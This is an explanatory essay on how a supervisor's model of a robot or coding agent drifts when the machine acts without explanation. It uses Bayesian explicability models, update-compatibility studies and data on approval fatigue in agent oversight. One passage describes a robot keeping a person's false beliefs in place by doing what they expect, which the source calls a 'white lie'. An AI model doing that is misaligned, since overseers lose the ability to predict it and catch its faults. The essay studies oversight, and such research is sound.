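# How a Supervisor's Mental Model of a Trusted Robot Drifts When the Robot Acts Without Explanation

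## The robot's model, the supervisor's model and what drift means

A person's mental model of a robot consists of their beliefs about what it can do, what information it has about its surroundings, which goal it pursues and how it will behave as a result. Supervisors depend on such models because knowing roughly what a robot will do next lets them leave it alone for a while, notice when something looks wrong and step in before it does damage. The subject belongs mostly to human-aware planning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a robot takes people's expectations into account when it chooses its actions. Much of the work and most of the vocabulary used below come from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University.

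Explanations take time, and the behavior a supervisor expects may be less efficient than the best the robot can do. Once the supervisor trusts the robot, the robot can skip the explanations and carry out its most efficient plan. The supervisor's mental model may then become less accurate, which may make it harder to tell when the robot has gone wrong. Neither effect is obvious, and there are reasons to expect the opposite, since people also learn about a machine by watching it work.

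### A robot that fetches coffee

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) studies the basic case, in which a robot carries out a series of tasks and a person is responsible for the result. For each task, the person can watch the robot or do something else, and can stop the robot if they see an unexpected plan. In the experiment, participants supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds, choosing in each round between watching it and labeling pictures for extra points.

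In the second of the experiment's four tasks, the robot has to bring coffee to a room on a grid map. The participant sees one map and the robot plans with another. The instructions say that the robot should follow the shortest path, so the participant expects it to take the best route on the participant's map, which costs 12. The robot's map contains a shortcut that costs 6, but the shortcut is impassable on the participant's map. The long route also costs 12 on the robot's map, so the robot incurs 6 units of extra cost whenever it does what the participant expects.

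The instructions also warned participants that the robot might sense or believe something about the map that they did not, and that it might be mistaken. A participant who saw the robot turn toward the blocked passage could therefore think either that it had better information or that it was about to fail.

### Three models

Planners use a formal model to state exactly how the two maps differ. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) builds a model from five parts: a list of facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. Every action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can perform it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). For the coffee robot, the facts would include the square it occupies, whether it is carrying the coffee, and which squares are passable.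 A plan π is a sequence of actions. Its cost $C(\pi, M)$ in a model $M$ is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan does not reach the goal in that model, so the same plan can cost 6 in one model and infinity in another.

The robot plans with its own model, $M^R$. Here, the optimal plan in $M^R$ is the shortcut, which the robot takes without explanation. The supervisor's model of the robot, $M_h^R$, is what the supervisor believes the robot's model to be, and the supervisor uses it to predict what the robot will do. The superscript stands for the thing described and the subscript for the person who holds the description.

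Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, add the supervisor's task model, $M_h^*$, which holds what she thinks is true of the task and the right way to do it, whatever the robot does. Suppose a supervisor watches the coffee robot head for the blocked passage without hesitating. She may well conclude that the robot's map shows an opening there, which changes $M_h^R$. If she trusts the robot enough, she may also conclude that there *is* an opening, which changes $M_h^*$. Zahedi and colleagues note that a supervisor with little trust may take a difference between the two models as a sign that the robot misunderstands the task, while one with too much trust may accept information she ought to reject. Many of the systems they surveyed are built on the assumption that an update to one of these models carries over to the other.

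The separation matters because a supervisor uses $M_h^R$ to predict the robot's behavior and $M_h^*$ to judge it, and can do one well and the other badly. Someone who has worked for years with a badly programmed machine may foresee all its mistakes.

In the coffee experiment the difference does not show at first, because the participant learns both what the building is like and what the robot should do in it from a single map. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues also assume that the robot's model is correct. The shortcut is open, so a participant who stops the robot there keeps it from doing its job. This simplification is sensible for a study of trust, but it excludes the case in which the surprising plan is a real failure. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati state in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* that the robot's model need not be correct, and that a robot can explain itself only in terms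 of the model it has.

### How far a plan departs from expectation

The explicability score measures how well a plan matches what the supervisor expects. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues define it as

$$EX(\pi) = -\delta(\pi^E, \pi)$$

where $\pi^E$ is the plan the supervisor expects, $\pi$ is the plan the robot follows, and δ is a distance between them. A score of 0 means that the robot did what the supervisor expected, and every departure makes the score negative.

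A common choice for δ is the extra cost of the robot's plan over the expected plan, with both costs counted in the supervisor's model. The long coffee route then scores 0. The shortcut scores minus infinity, since in the supervisor's model it cannot be done at all. Not every surprise is so extreme. In the experiment's fourth task, where the robot carries coffee from one room to another, the expected plan costs 13 on the participant's map and the robot's optimal plan costs 19 on that same map. The optimal plan scores −6: wasteful to the participant's eye, but possible. (On the robot's own map the expected plan would have cost 500.)

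Sreedharan and colleagues describe another distance, which ignores cost and compares the actions in the two plans. Of all the distinct actions in the two plans, it takes the fraction that appear in both and subtracts that fraction from 1. If the long coffee route had 12 distinct actions and the shortcut 6, with 3 in common, the distance would be 1 − 3/15, or 0.8. The shortcut would then score −0.8, whereas the cost measure gave it minus infinity. Both measures rank the two routes in the same order, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure, so a researcher who wants to know how surprised people are has to find out which measure those people use.

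An explanation changes the model the supervisor uses to judge the robot's plan, but not the plan itself. A message ε turns $M_h^R$ into $M_h^R + \varepsilon$. If the message is that the passage is open, the shortcut has a cost of 6 in the updated model, becomes the plan the supervisor expects, and scores 0.

A plan is explicable if it matches the supervisor's expectations, either as it stands or after an explanation. The long route and the shortcut with its message are both explicable.

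### Drift, and how to measure it

The explicability score compares one plan with one set of expectations. Drift is a decline, over weeks or months, in how accurately the supervisor's model predicts the robot's behavior.

There are two problems with defining drift more directly, as a growing number of differences between $M^R$ and $M_h^R$. First, the differences are hard to measure. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) measures the error in what a *robot* has learned as the squared distance between the parameters it has and the parameters it should have. Nobody can read a person's parameters in the same way, and the review calls direct measurement of a human mental model "difficult if not impossible". Second, many differences do no harm. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) argue that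 teammates can share a mental state without synchronizing every piece of information, and that sharing only what is necessary is more practical because people can keep only so much in mind. If the coffee robot never visits the third floor, a supervisor's outdated map of that floor has no bearing on the robot's work.

Prediction avoids both problems. The tester pauses the robot at a point where it could go more than one way, asks the supervisor what it will do next, and then lets it continue. Accuracy at time $t$ is the share of correct answers:

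$$A(t) = \frac{\text{correct predictions at time } t}{\text{questions asked at time } t}$$

Suppose a supervisor answers 18 of 20 questions about the robot correctly in January and 12 of 20 in June. Her accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60%. Unless the June questions were harder or the fall could be due to chance, her model has drifted.

*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) scored people this way. Participants predicted a robot's sequence of actions after seeing it reach none, one or two of its targets, and the researchers computed how often they were right. The result also gives a reason not to ask people which robot they find easiest to work with. After seeing two targets reached, participants predicted best with a robot whose plans were designed to be clear by that point. But they often called that robot's first two moves confusing or frustrating, and they did not reliably prefer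 it to a robot designed to be clear after one target.

A supervisor with a correct model of the robot can still give wrong answers. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish explicable behavior from predictable behavior. If three routes to a goal are equally short, all of them are explicable, but the supervisor cannot predict which one the robot will take. People also reason less or more well than planners do, and Zahedi and colleagues note in their survey that a human and a machine with identical information may reach different decisions. A careful test would therefore put the same questions to a second group who have been given the robot's own map. If both groups do worse in June, the questions got harder, but if only the supervisors do worse, their beliefs about the robot are the cause.

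Other measures are easier to collect, but each measures something slightly different. In the coffee experiment, participants rated from 0 to 10 after every round how well they could predict the robot from moment to moment, and the researchers averaged this rating with three others to get a trust score. The rating measures subjective understanding, which is how well a person believes they understand the robot, rather than objective understanding, which is how well they predict it. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues collected trust ratings, the cost of the robot's plans and the time spent watching, but no predictions, so their data cannot show whether anyone's model became more or less accurate.

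Behavior is another way to infer a supervisor's mental model. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) had people steer an avatar past a virtual agent in a grid world and found that people's moves revealed information about their mental models of the agent. A supervisor's use of the stop button might do the same, but it also depends on trust, because a trusting supervisor may let a surprising plan continue. Surprise is no more reliable as a guide. In their model of repeated tasks, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that an odd plan surprises people less each time they see it, and that they may eventually ignore it. A supervisor who no longer reacts to the shortcut may have learned that the passage is open, or may have stopped caring how the robot delivers the coffee.

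### Three ways to have an inaccurate model

A supervisor who predicts badly in June has not necessarily drifted. It depends on how she got there.

The supervisor's model may have been wrong from the start. Everyone in the coffee experiment began with a wrong model because the researchers gave them the wrong map. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues give another example from a simulated Mars mission. The rover can carry soil, rock and metal samples together, but the astronaut supervising it does not know this and expects it to empty its store before each new sample. If the rover never explains, the astronaut may stay wrong for years. That error may be serious, but the astronaut's model has not become less accurate.

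A supervisor's model can also go out of date when the robot or its work changes and her beliefs stay the same. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that searches a building after a disaster while a commander directs it from outside. The commander has a map, but walls have collapsed, some paths have closed and others have opened. The robot may also have lost a capability or have a new goal. It may have good reason not to report every change, since too many messages would burden a busy commander. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the same kind of setting, where human and robot may start with identical models that diverge as the robot's better sensors gather more information. In the coffee robot example, suppose that the passage really was blocked in January and that someone cleared it in March. The supervisor's prediction that the robot will take the long route was right in January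 and is wrong in June, although her beliefs have not changed. New tasks can have the same effect if they take the robot into parts of the building that her model covers badly.

The last possibility is that the robot stays the same and the supervisor's beliefs become less accurate. If the robot told her in January that the passage was open, she may have forgotten by June and go back to predicting the long route. She may also draw the wrong conclusion from something she saw. After watching the robot go through what her map shows as an obstacle, she might decide that it can push obstacles aside, and then predict that it will go straight through the next one, which is solid.

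Only the last two cases are drift. A single test cannot tell any of the cases apart, so a measurement at the start is essential. Repeating some of the old questions later helps to distinguish the two kinds of drift. If the supervisor gives the same answers she gave in January and they are now wrong, her model is out of date. If the robot still does what it did in January but her answers have become less accurate, she has forgotten something or made a wrong inference.

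### The two claims

The first claim to test is that unexplained optimal action causes drift, meaning that the accuracy of a supervisor's model falls further when the robot acts without explanation than it would if the same robot, in the same building, had explained itself or kept to the plans its supervisor expected. The comparison is necessary because some supervisors' models will go out of date anyway, as passages open and robots acquire new software. A supervisor whose model is as inaccurate in June as it was in January is not evidence for the claim, even if the robot told her nothing.

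A supervisor who asks for fewer explanations can be one who understands the robot well. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that people need fewer explanations from one another as their mental models improve, which is how long-time collaborators come to work together almost without speaking. They also observe that people ask for fewer explanations from those they trust. A supervisor's silence alone therefore doesn't show whether she no longer needs explanations or just trusts the robot enough not to ask.

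Existing theory does little to settle which of the two a trusted robot produces. In the model of Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, trust rises and falls from task to task, but nothing learned in one task carries over to the next, so the supervisor's beliefs cannot improve or decay. Zahedi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022 and found no system that supported a collaboration over many tasks in which earlier results affect later ones.

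The second claim is that drift hides faults, which does not follow from the first. A fault is robot behavior that fails what the supervisor wants, either because the robot is mistaken (its map shows a blocked passage as open) or because it pursues the wrong goal. The argument for the claim is that a supervisor recognizes a fault partly by its strangeness, and loses that signal when they can no longer say what normal behavior looks like. But a supervisor may have no idea which way the robot goes and still notice that the coffee has not come. Noticing faults that show up in the result requires only a sound task model, $M_h^*$. An inaccurate $M_h^R$ could matter most for faults that leave the result looking right or do their damage before any result appears.

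## What happens to the supervisor's model when nobody is watching

A supervisor who labels pictures while the robot fetches coffee never sees the route. She sees a cup of coffee, or no cup.

### What the supervisor learns from a delivered coffee

Say she isn't sure whether the robot takes the long route (L) or the shortcut (S). Bayes' rule gives her new odds once the coffee arrives:

$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{coffee})}{P(L \mid \text{coffee})} = \frac{P(\text{coffee} \mid S)}{P(\text{coffee} \mid L)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(L)}$$

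If she thinks either route would get the coffee to her 95% of the time, the middle fraction equals 1 and her odds don't change, even after a hundred deliveries.

The same deliveries do change how much she trusts the robot. If she starts undecided between a good robot that delivers 95% of the time and a poor one that delivers 60% of the time, five deliveries in a row should make her about 91% sure she has the good one, though she has learned nothing about how it works.

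She may even become more confident in a false belief. Her map shows the passage as impassable, so she believes a robot that tried the shortcut would never arrive. Suppose she half suspects that the robot might try it anyway, and it does. When the coffee arrives, she will conclude that the robot didn't take the shortcut.

Some results carry more information than this. The shortcut takes half as long as the long route, so a supervisor who timed the deliveries might notice that they were too quick. A failed delivery might lead her to check the robot. But a trusted robot seldom fails, and few people time coffee deliveries.

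People also seem to learn little from each result. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 participants answered 30 questions each with an AI's help. On each question they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, found out whether it was right, and then rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases. It changed more often when the result was far from what the participant expected, and less often when the participant already thought highly of the AI. One more success from a trusted robot is therefore the kind of result least likely to change a supervisor's expectations. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged rating may hide a small change of belief, or may just reflect a habit of rounding.

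Many programmers supervise by results when they use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little help. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes interviews with users of a tool that displays an agent's steps. Participants did not follow the whole record. Some cared mainly about the final outcome and trusted the agent with everything in between, while others inspected the steps often to keep a sense of control.

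### Old errors and new ones

Nothing described so far makes the supervisor's model less accurate. As long as the robot and its tasks stay the same, a supervisor who doesn't watch misses corrections that watching might have brought, but she picks up no new errors. A participant in the coffee experiment who never watched would have the same wrong map after the tenth round as before the first.

Drift while nobody watches therefore requires change or forgetting (long-term studies of users offer some evidence on forgetting).

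A simple model shows how change and watching interact. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. During each task, a share $c$ of the supervisor's correct beliefs about the robot goes out of date. She watches a task with probability ω, the monitoring rate, and a watched task corrects any given outdated belief with probability $r$. If $x_t$ is the outdated share of her beliefs after $t$ tasks, then

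$$x_{t+1} = x_t + c\,(1 - x_t) - \omega r\, x_t$$

The share stops changing when beliefs go out of date as fast as she corrects them, which happens at

$$x^* = \frac{c}{c + \omega r}$$

Suppose one correct belief in fifty goes out of date per task ($c = 0.02$) and $r = 0.3$. The outdated share then settles at about 8% with a monitoring rate of 0.721 and about 22% with a rate of 0.233, two of the rates that Zahedi, Verma and colleagues estimated. If the supervisor watches one task in twenty, it settles at 57%. If $c$ is zero, the outdated share never rises, however little she watches.

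In this model, accuracy falls for a while and then levels off. If a supervisor whose outdated share is 8% cuts her watching from 0.721 to 0.233, that share rises toward 22%. Half of the rise happens within about seven tasks, and after 28 tasks the share is within a percentage point of 22%. A researcher who began testing her then would find steady accuracy and might conclude that no drift had occurred.

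A supervisor who isn't watching the robot can still read its explanations later. If the robot's messages correct an outdated belief with probability $e$ per task, the share of her beliefs that are outdated settles at roughly $c/(c + \omega r + e)$. With $e = 0.1$, a supervisor who watches 23% of tasks has about 11% of her beliefs out of date, compared with 22% without messages. Chakraborti and colleagues argued similarly that explanation keeps a person's and a robot's understanding aligned over a long collaboration, and that too little communication leaves people less aware of what the team is doing. If they are right, a lack of explanation does the most harm when the robot changes quickly and the supervisor rarely watches.

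The value of $r$ is the weakest part of the illustration. In the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed, ratings changed in about a third of cases, which happens to be close to 0.3. But those ratings concerned how often the AI was right, not how it worked, and a rating can change without becoming more accurate. The model also treats all beliefs alike, but watching a task can correct only beliefs relevant to that task, so someone who watches a hundred coffee deliveries learns nothing about the third floor.

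### When an update changes the robot

When someone clears a blocked passage, one or two of the supervisor's beliefs become outdated. A software update can make many beliefs outdated overnight, and a robot that keeps learning on the job changes without any announced update. The coding tool in *From Watching to Steering* has an agent that learns this way, building up skills from its work with a user. Its designers wanted the agent to adapt without becoming opaque, so the tool shows users each skill's history and the conditions under which the agent applies it.

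Suppose an update makes a fifth of a supervisor's beliefs outdated and nothing changes afterward. With $r = 0.3$ as before, she corrects half of the outdated beliefs within about three tasks if she watches 72% of the time, and within about ten if she watches 23%.

An update can do harm even if it improves the machine. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes new mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

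Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's mental model if it introduces no errors where she has learned to rely on the AI. Write $h_1$ for the old version and $h_2$ for the new one, $m(x)$ for the statement that the user trusts the AI on case $x$, and $A(x, u)$ for the statement that $u$ is the right action there. The update is compatible if, for every $x$,

$$m(x) \land A(x, h_1(x)) \Rightarrow A(x, h_2(x))$$

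Developers seldom know what each user trusts, so there is also a compatibility score that leaves the user out:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means no new errors.

Online workers played a game with an AI partner named Marvin in a study of how incompatible updates affect people. Marvin labels boxes as defective or not. The player can accept the label, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong, or work out the answer for certain and earn nothing. Marvin starts out right 80% of the time, so a player who accepts every label breaks even on average. To make money, the player has to learn which boxes Marvin gets wrong, such as the blue squares.

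Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so Marvin still failed on small blue squares but now handled the large ones. These players did better than players whose Marvin never changed. For others, the update introduced errors on boxes that Marvin used to get right. They did worse than players who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the updated Marvin's mistakes from scratch.

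The players saw the result of every decision, which is about as much feedback as a user can get. A supervisor who watches only a quarter of her robot's tasks would presumably take several times as long to relearn.

A compatible update can also make a player's mental model less accurate. A player who still avoids all blue squares after the compatible update is now wrong about the large ones. She predicts Marvin less well than before, so her model has drifted by the definition used here, but she loses only the few cents she could have earned by accepting those labels. The same drop in accuracy would cost her more for boxes she no longer checks.

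Ordinary training does little to keep updates compatible. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict repeat offending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version fails on 60% of the cases that the old version got right. They tested adding a penalty to the training objective for mistakes on those cases. Developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, though high compatibility could require a large loss.

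Users also have to find out what an update changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the difficulty of understanding how an update has altered a system's reasoning. The paper argues that the problem is worst for people who already know the system and are confident in it, and that opacity may lengthen the period in which a team performs below its old level, which would mean a lower $r$ in the illustration above. The paper doesn't measure these effects, but a recent experiment shows how little people can learn from watching an updated machine.

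In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a simulated agent to collect colored balls on a grid and avoid lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, the software picked a new version to match the corrections, and most participants then chose between the old version and the new one. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse. One group watched both versions on the board where they had just corrected the agent. When the new version was worse on average across 18 test boards, this group chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. A group that watched both versions on a board where the versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

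The familiar board helped people judge how the agent would do on that board but misled them about the others. A supervisor who checks the robot's usual coffee run after an update and finds it unchanged may be similarly misled about its other tasks.

### Does less approval mean less watching?

Coding agents provide large amounts of data on how supervision changes with experience. Their users can approve actions one by one, interrupt the agent while it works, or let it finish and check the result.

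Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but do so differently, and that their interruptions suggest some form of active monitoring.

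That may be true, but people can interrupt more without watching more. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent at the next request, and needs to interrupt only after they stop approving each one. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions take little understanding of what the agent is doing. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a person can notice a stuck agent just from how long it has taken.

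*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset, contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Over eight months, the proportion of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code grew from under 20% to over 50%, while the rate at which users interrupted turns stayed stable at 4.5%. A stable rate across all users could hide a rise among experienced ones, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, but it provides no sign that people watch more closely as they delegate more.

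Far more often, users objected afterward. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent wrote all the code. These users were clearly not passive. But someone can reject the coffee without knowing which route the robot took to bring it, and an objection to finished work likewise shows only that the user looked at the result.

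Approvals are even poorer evidence that a supervisor is watching. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, and the testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were not working on their own code. Even so, most approved a command that a careful reader would have stopped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

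People do pay attention to some requests. According to the same company figures, users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan also contains much more of what a supervisor needs to predict the agent. A user who stops approving single commands but keeps reading plans might therefore lose very little of their ability to predict it.

Less approval therefore doesn't imply less watching, because much of the approval was given without watching. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research to note that a permission request does not ensure that the user understands it, and that monitoring an agent in real time is a separate form of oversight from reviewing its work afterward. To measure ω, researchers need to record where people look, because neither approvals nor interruptions give its value. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake,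 Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze, cursor movements and keystrokes of participants working with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent delivered defective code that still passed the automatic checks, so a participant who looked only at the checks could not tell it from sound code.

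## What a supervisor infers from unexplained actions that are seen

Suppose the supervisor looks up from her pictures just as the robot turns into a passage her map shows as blocked. It comes out the other end and brings her the coffee. She has now seen the route as well as the result, but nobody has explained why the robot took it. She could decide that the passage is open, that the robot can push obstacles aside, that it is broken and got lucky, or that she has no idea how it works. What she learns depends on which of these explanations she thinks of.

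### An observer who allows for being wrong

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a supervisor who holds several hypotheses about the robot's model, each of which assigns a probability to every route the robot might take. When she sees the robot take a route, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) uses the same kind of inference to model how people work out a robot's goals, and reports that people also judge a robot's confidence and the weight of its load from its movements.

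A common way to fill in the probabilities is to assume that the robot usually, but not always, prefers cheap behavior:

$$P(\tau \mid M) \propto e^{-\beta\, C(\tau, M)}$$

Here τ is the behavior, $C$ is its cost as before, and β is how reliably the supervisor expects the robot to choose the lowest-cost option. If β is very large, she expects only the lowest-cost routes. If β is zero, she considers every route equally likely, whatever its cost.

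Sreedharan and colleagues add a catch-all hypothesis, the model $M^0$, which stands for "I do not know how this robot works". Under this model, every possible behavior has the same small probability, as if the robot moved at random. They assume that people start out with little belief in it, but turn to it when they realize they never knew the robot well or suspect a malfunction.

They then define explicability as the belief that remains outside the catch-all:

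$$EX(\tau) \propto 1 - P(M^0 \mid \tau)$$

Behavior is explicable if the observer can attribute it to a model she already had in mind, even if that model is wrong. When she has only one model in mind, this definition agrees with the distance-based score under suitable assumptions about the probabilities.

### Two sightings of the shortcut

The coffee example shows how quickly the catch-all can take over (the numbers are only illustrative). Say the supervisor gives a probability of 0.95 to the model on her map, in which the passage is blocked, and 0.05 to the catch-all. Under the map model the shortcut has a probability of 0.001, which leaves room for a glitch. Under the catch-all it has a probability of 0.02, as if the robot picked one of fifty routes at random. After one sighting,

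$$P(M^0 \mid \text{shortcut}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.02}{0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.001} \approx 0.51$$

A second sighting lifts this to 0.95. Neither hypothesis predicted the shortcut well, but the catch-all predicted it less badly.

Now suppose the robot makes a real mistake, such as wheeling the coffee into an empty storeroom, and that this also has a probability of 0.001 under the map model and 0.02 under the catch-all. Before she saw the shortcut, the supervisor would have given the storeroom trip a probability of about 0.002. After seeing the shortcut twice, she gives it about 0.019, roughly ten times as much. The mistake would therefore surprise her less, which matters if she relies on surprise to catch faults.

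The sightings also make her other predictions worse. Suppose her map is right for some task, and the map model gives the correct route a probability of 0.9. She expects that route with a probability of 0.86 before the sightings and only 0.06 afterward. It is still her best guess, because the catch-all spreads its probability evenly and every other route gets only about 0.02. She can therefore name the robot's next move as well as before, so to detect the change, a tester would also have to ask how sure she is.

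Both results depend on carrying the supervisor's beliefs over from one task to the next. Sreedharan and colleagues built their framework for single encounters. For longer relationships, they suggest carrying beliefs over when a person is inferring the robot's goal or predicting its next action, but advise more care with explicability, because people may get used to odd behavior. The calculation also assumes that doubt about one route spreads to everything the robot does, though a supervisor could just as well decide that she was wrong about one corridor.

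### When she thinks of the right explanation

Suppose instead that she considers from the start that the passage might be open. She gives this a probability of 0.01, taken from the map model, and expects the robot to use the shortcut with probability 0.9 if the passage is open.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After one sighting | After two sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is blocked (her map) | 0.94 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |
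| The passage is open | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.997 |
| Catch-all | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

From a single unexplained trip, she has learned most of what she would have learned from an explanation. Seeing it also makes the storeroom trip stand out more. If the storeroom trip has a probability of 0.001 under the open-passage model too, she gives it a probability of about 0.001 after two sightings, roughly half her initial estimate.

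Her starting belief that the passage is open hardly matters, as long as she considers the possibility. The shortcut is 45 times as likely if the passage is open as it is under the catch-all, so even a starting belief of 0.001 grows to 0.32 after she sees the shortcut once and 0.97 after she sees it twice. In this model, whether unexplained action causes drift depends on whether the right explanation is among those she considers.

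A wrong explanation can account for the shortcut equally well. If the supervisor never thinks of an open passage but gives a probability of 0.01 to the idea that the robot can push obstacles aside, that probability rises to 0.82 after one sighting. She will then predict the coffee run correctly but wrongly expect the robot to push solid obstacles aside. If she considers both explanations and finds them equally plausible, each ends up with a probability near 0.5, and she can't tell which is right however many trips she sees through the same passage. By Sreedharan and colleagues' definition, the shortcut is explicable in all of these cases.

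The robot's earlier behavior can also slow her down. A robot often earns trust by doing what its supervisor expects, which here means taking the long route. Suppose the probability that it takes the long route is 0.9 if the passage is blocked and 0.001 if it is open. Each trip by the long route then cancels one sighting of the shortcut. After ten such trips, she needs ten sightings of the shortcut to return to her original belief, and an eleventh to convince her. A real supervisor would probably be convinced sooner, because she would suspect that something had changed.

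Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, also note that a robot can keep a person's false beliefs in place by doing what they expect, and suggest one could call this a white lie. A supervisor predicts a robot well for as long as it sticks to expected plans, but she learns nothing about what it would do otherwise.

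The 2021 paper also puts more weight on what happens after an observer settles on the catch-all. Once she finds that none of her models fits, she can think up a new one, so the catch-all may be only a stage on the way to a better explanation. But Sreedharan and colleagues leave open how people come up with the new hypothesis and which one they choose, and neither can be derived from the mathematics.

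### Which explanations people think of

In one experiment in their 2020 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues showed online workers part of a robot's path through an office and asked them what its goal was. The map showed coffee and mail, but it also showed a plant and a trash bin, and the instructions said that the robot might have other tasks. The robot could not move backward, so it could no longer reach the mail once it had gone far enough to one side. Anyone certain that the goal was either coffee or mail should then have answered coffee. When the path was direct, 28 of 31 participants did so, but when it was roundabout, 27 of 30 answered that the goal was neither.

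So people do abandon their initial hypotheses when the robot's behavior fits them badly. But a participant who answered "neither" may have had no idea what the robot was doing, which is the catch-all, or may have arrived at a new explanation, such as that the robot was going to empty the trash. The two affect a supervisor very differently.

Two other experiments tested finer predictions of the theory, and both results matched. In one, participants found an indirect path slightly more surprising on a map that offered more good alternatives (8.2 versus 7.6 on a 0–10 scale), though only 22 people's answers counted. In the other, participants found a path that suited two goals about as surprising as one that suited only one, but about 30 people per group was too few to rule out a modest difference. Nobody saw the same robot act oddly twice, so the experiments don't test how beliefs change with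 repetition.

Research with infants suggests that the supervisor might easily find the right explanation for the shortcut. *AGENT* (2021), a test of whether AI models reason about other agents as people do, draws on a 2003 experiment by Csibra and colleagues. Infants watched an agent take an effortful action to reach its goal, and inferred a hidden obstacle that made the action necessary. The coffee supervisor has to reason the other way, from a short route to a hidden opening. Both inferences assume that the agent is efficient, and a supervisor who trusts the robot is more likely to assume that.

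Adults tend to explain a robot's behavior by what it perceives, wants and thinks, as in "It saw that the passage was open." *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports that most of the human-like explanations that people expected for a robot's behavior were of these kinds. But people may attribute an action to the robot when something in the building caused it. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* cites research in which participants attributed outcomes to a robot's thinking even though they had clear information about how it made its decisions. A supervisor who does this might credit the robot with a new ability and never question the map.

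Some observers note only that something is missing. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people described what they inferred about agents that learn by trial and error, and one wrote, "I'm not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind".

People can misread a robot's actions even when they watch closely and the task is simple. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. The viewers all knew the task and had money at stake on the outcome. In one version, the arm threw away a reusable thermos and left the bottle on the table, and 42% of those who saw it said the robot had succeeded. In another, it put a marker in a mug, which some viewers took for disobedience. Viewers also often said the robot had physical trouble moving the bottle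 when it had actually frozen or picked up the wrong object.

### Does a surprise lower trust?

A supervisor who drifted into the catch-all might not stay there, because if she really thought that the robot moved at random, she would have no reason to expect her coffee. She would trust the robot less, watch it more and ask it what it was doing, which would improve her model. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) supports part of this argument. Participants wanted to know the reason for a robot's unexpected behavior even when the robot had not failed, so that they could understand the world from its perspective.

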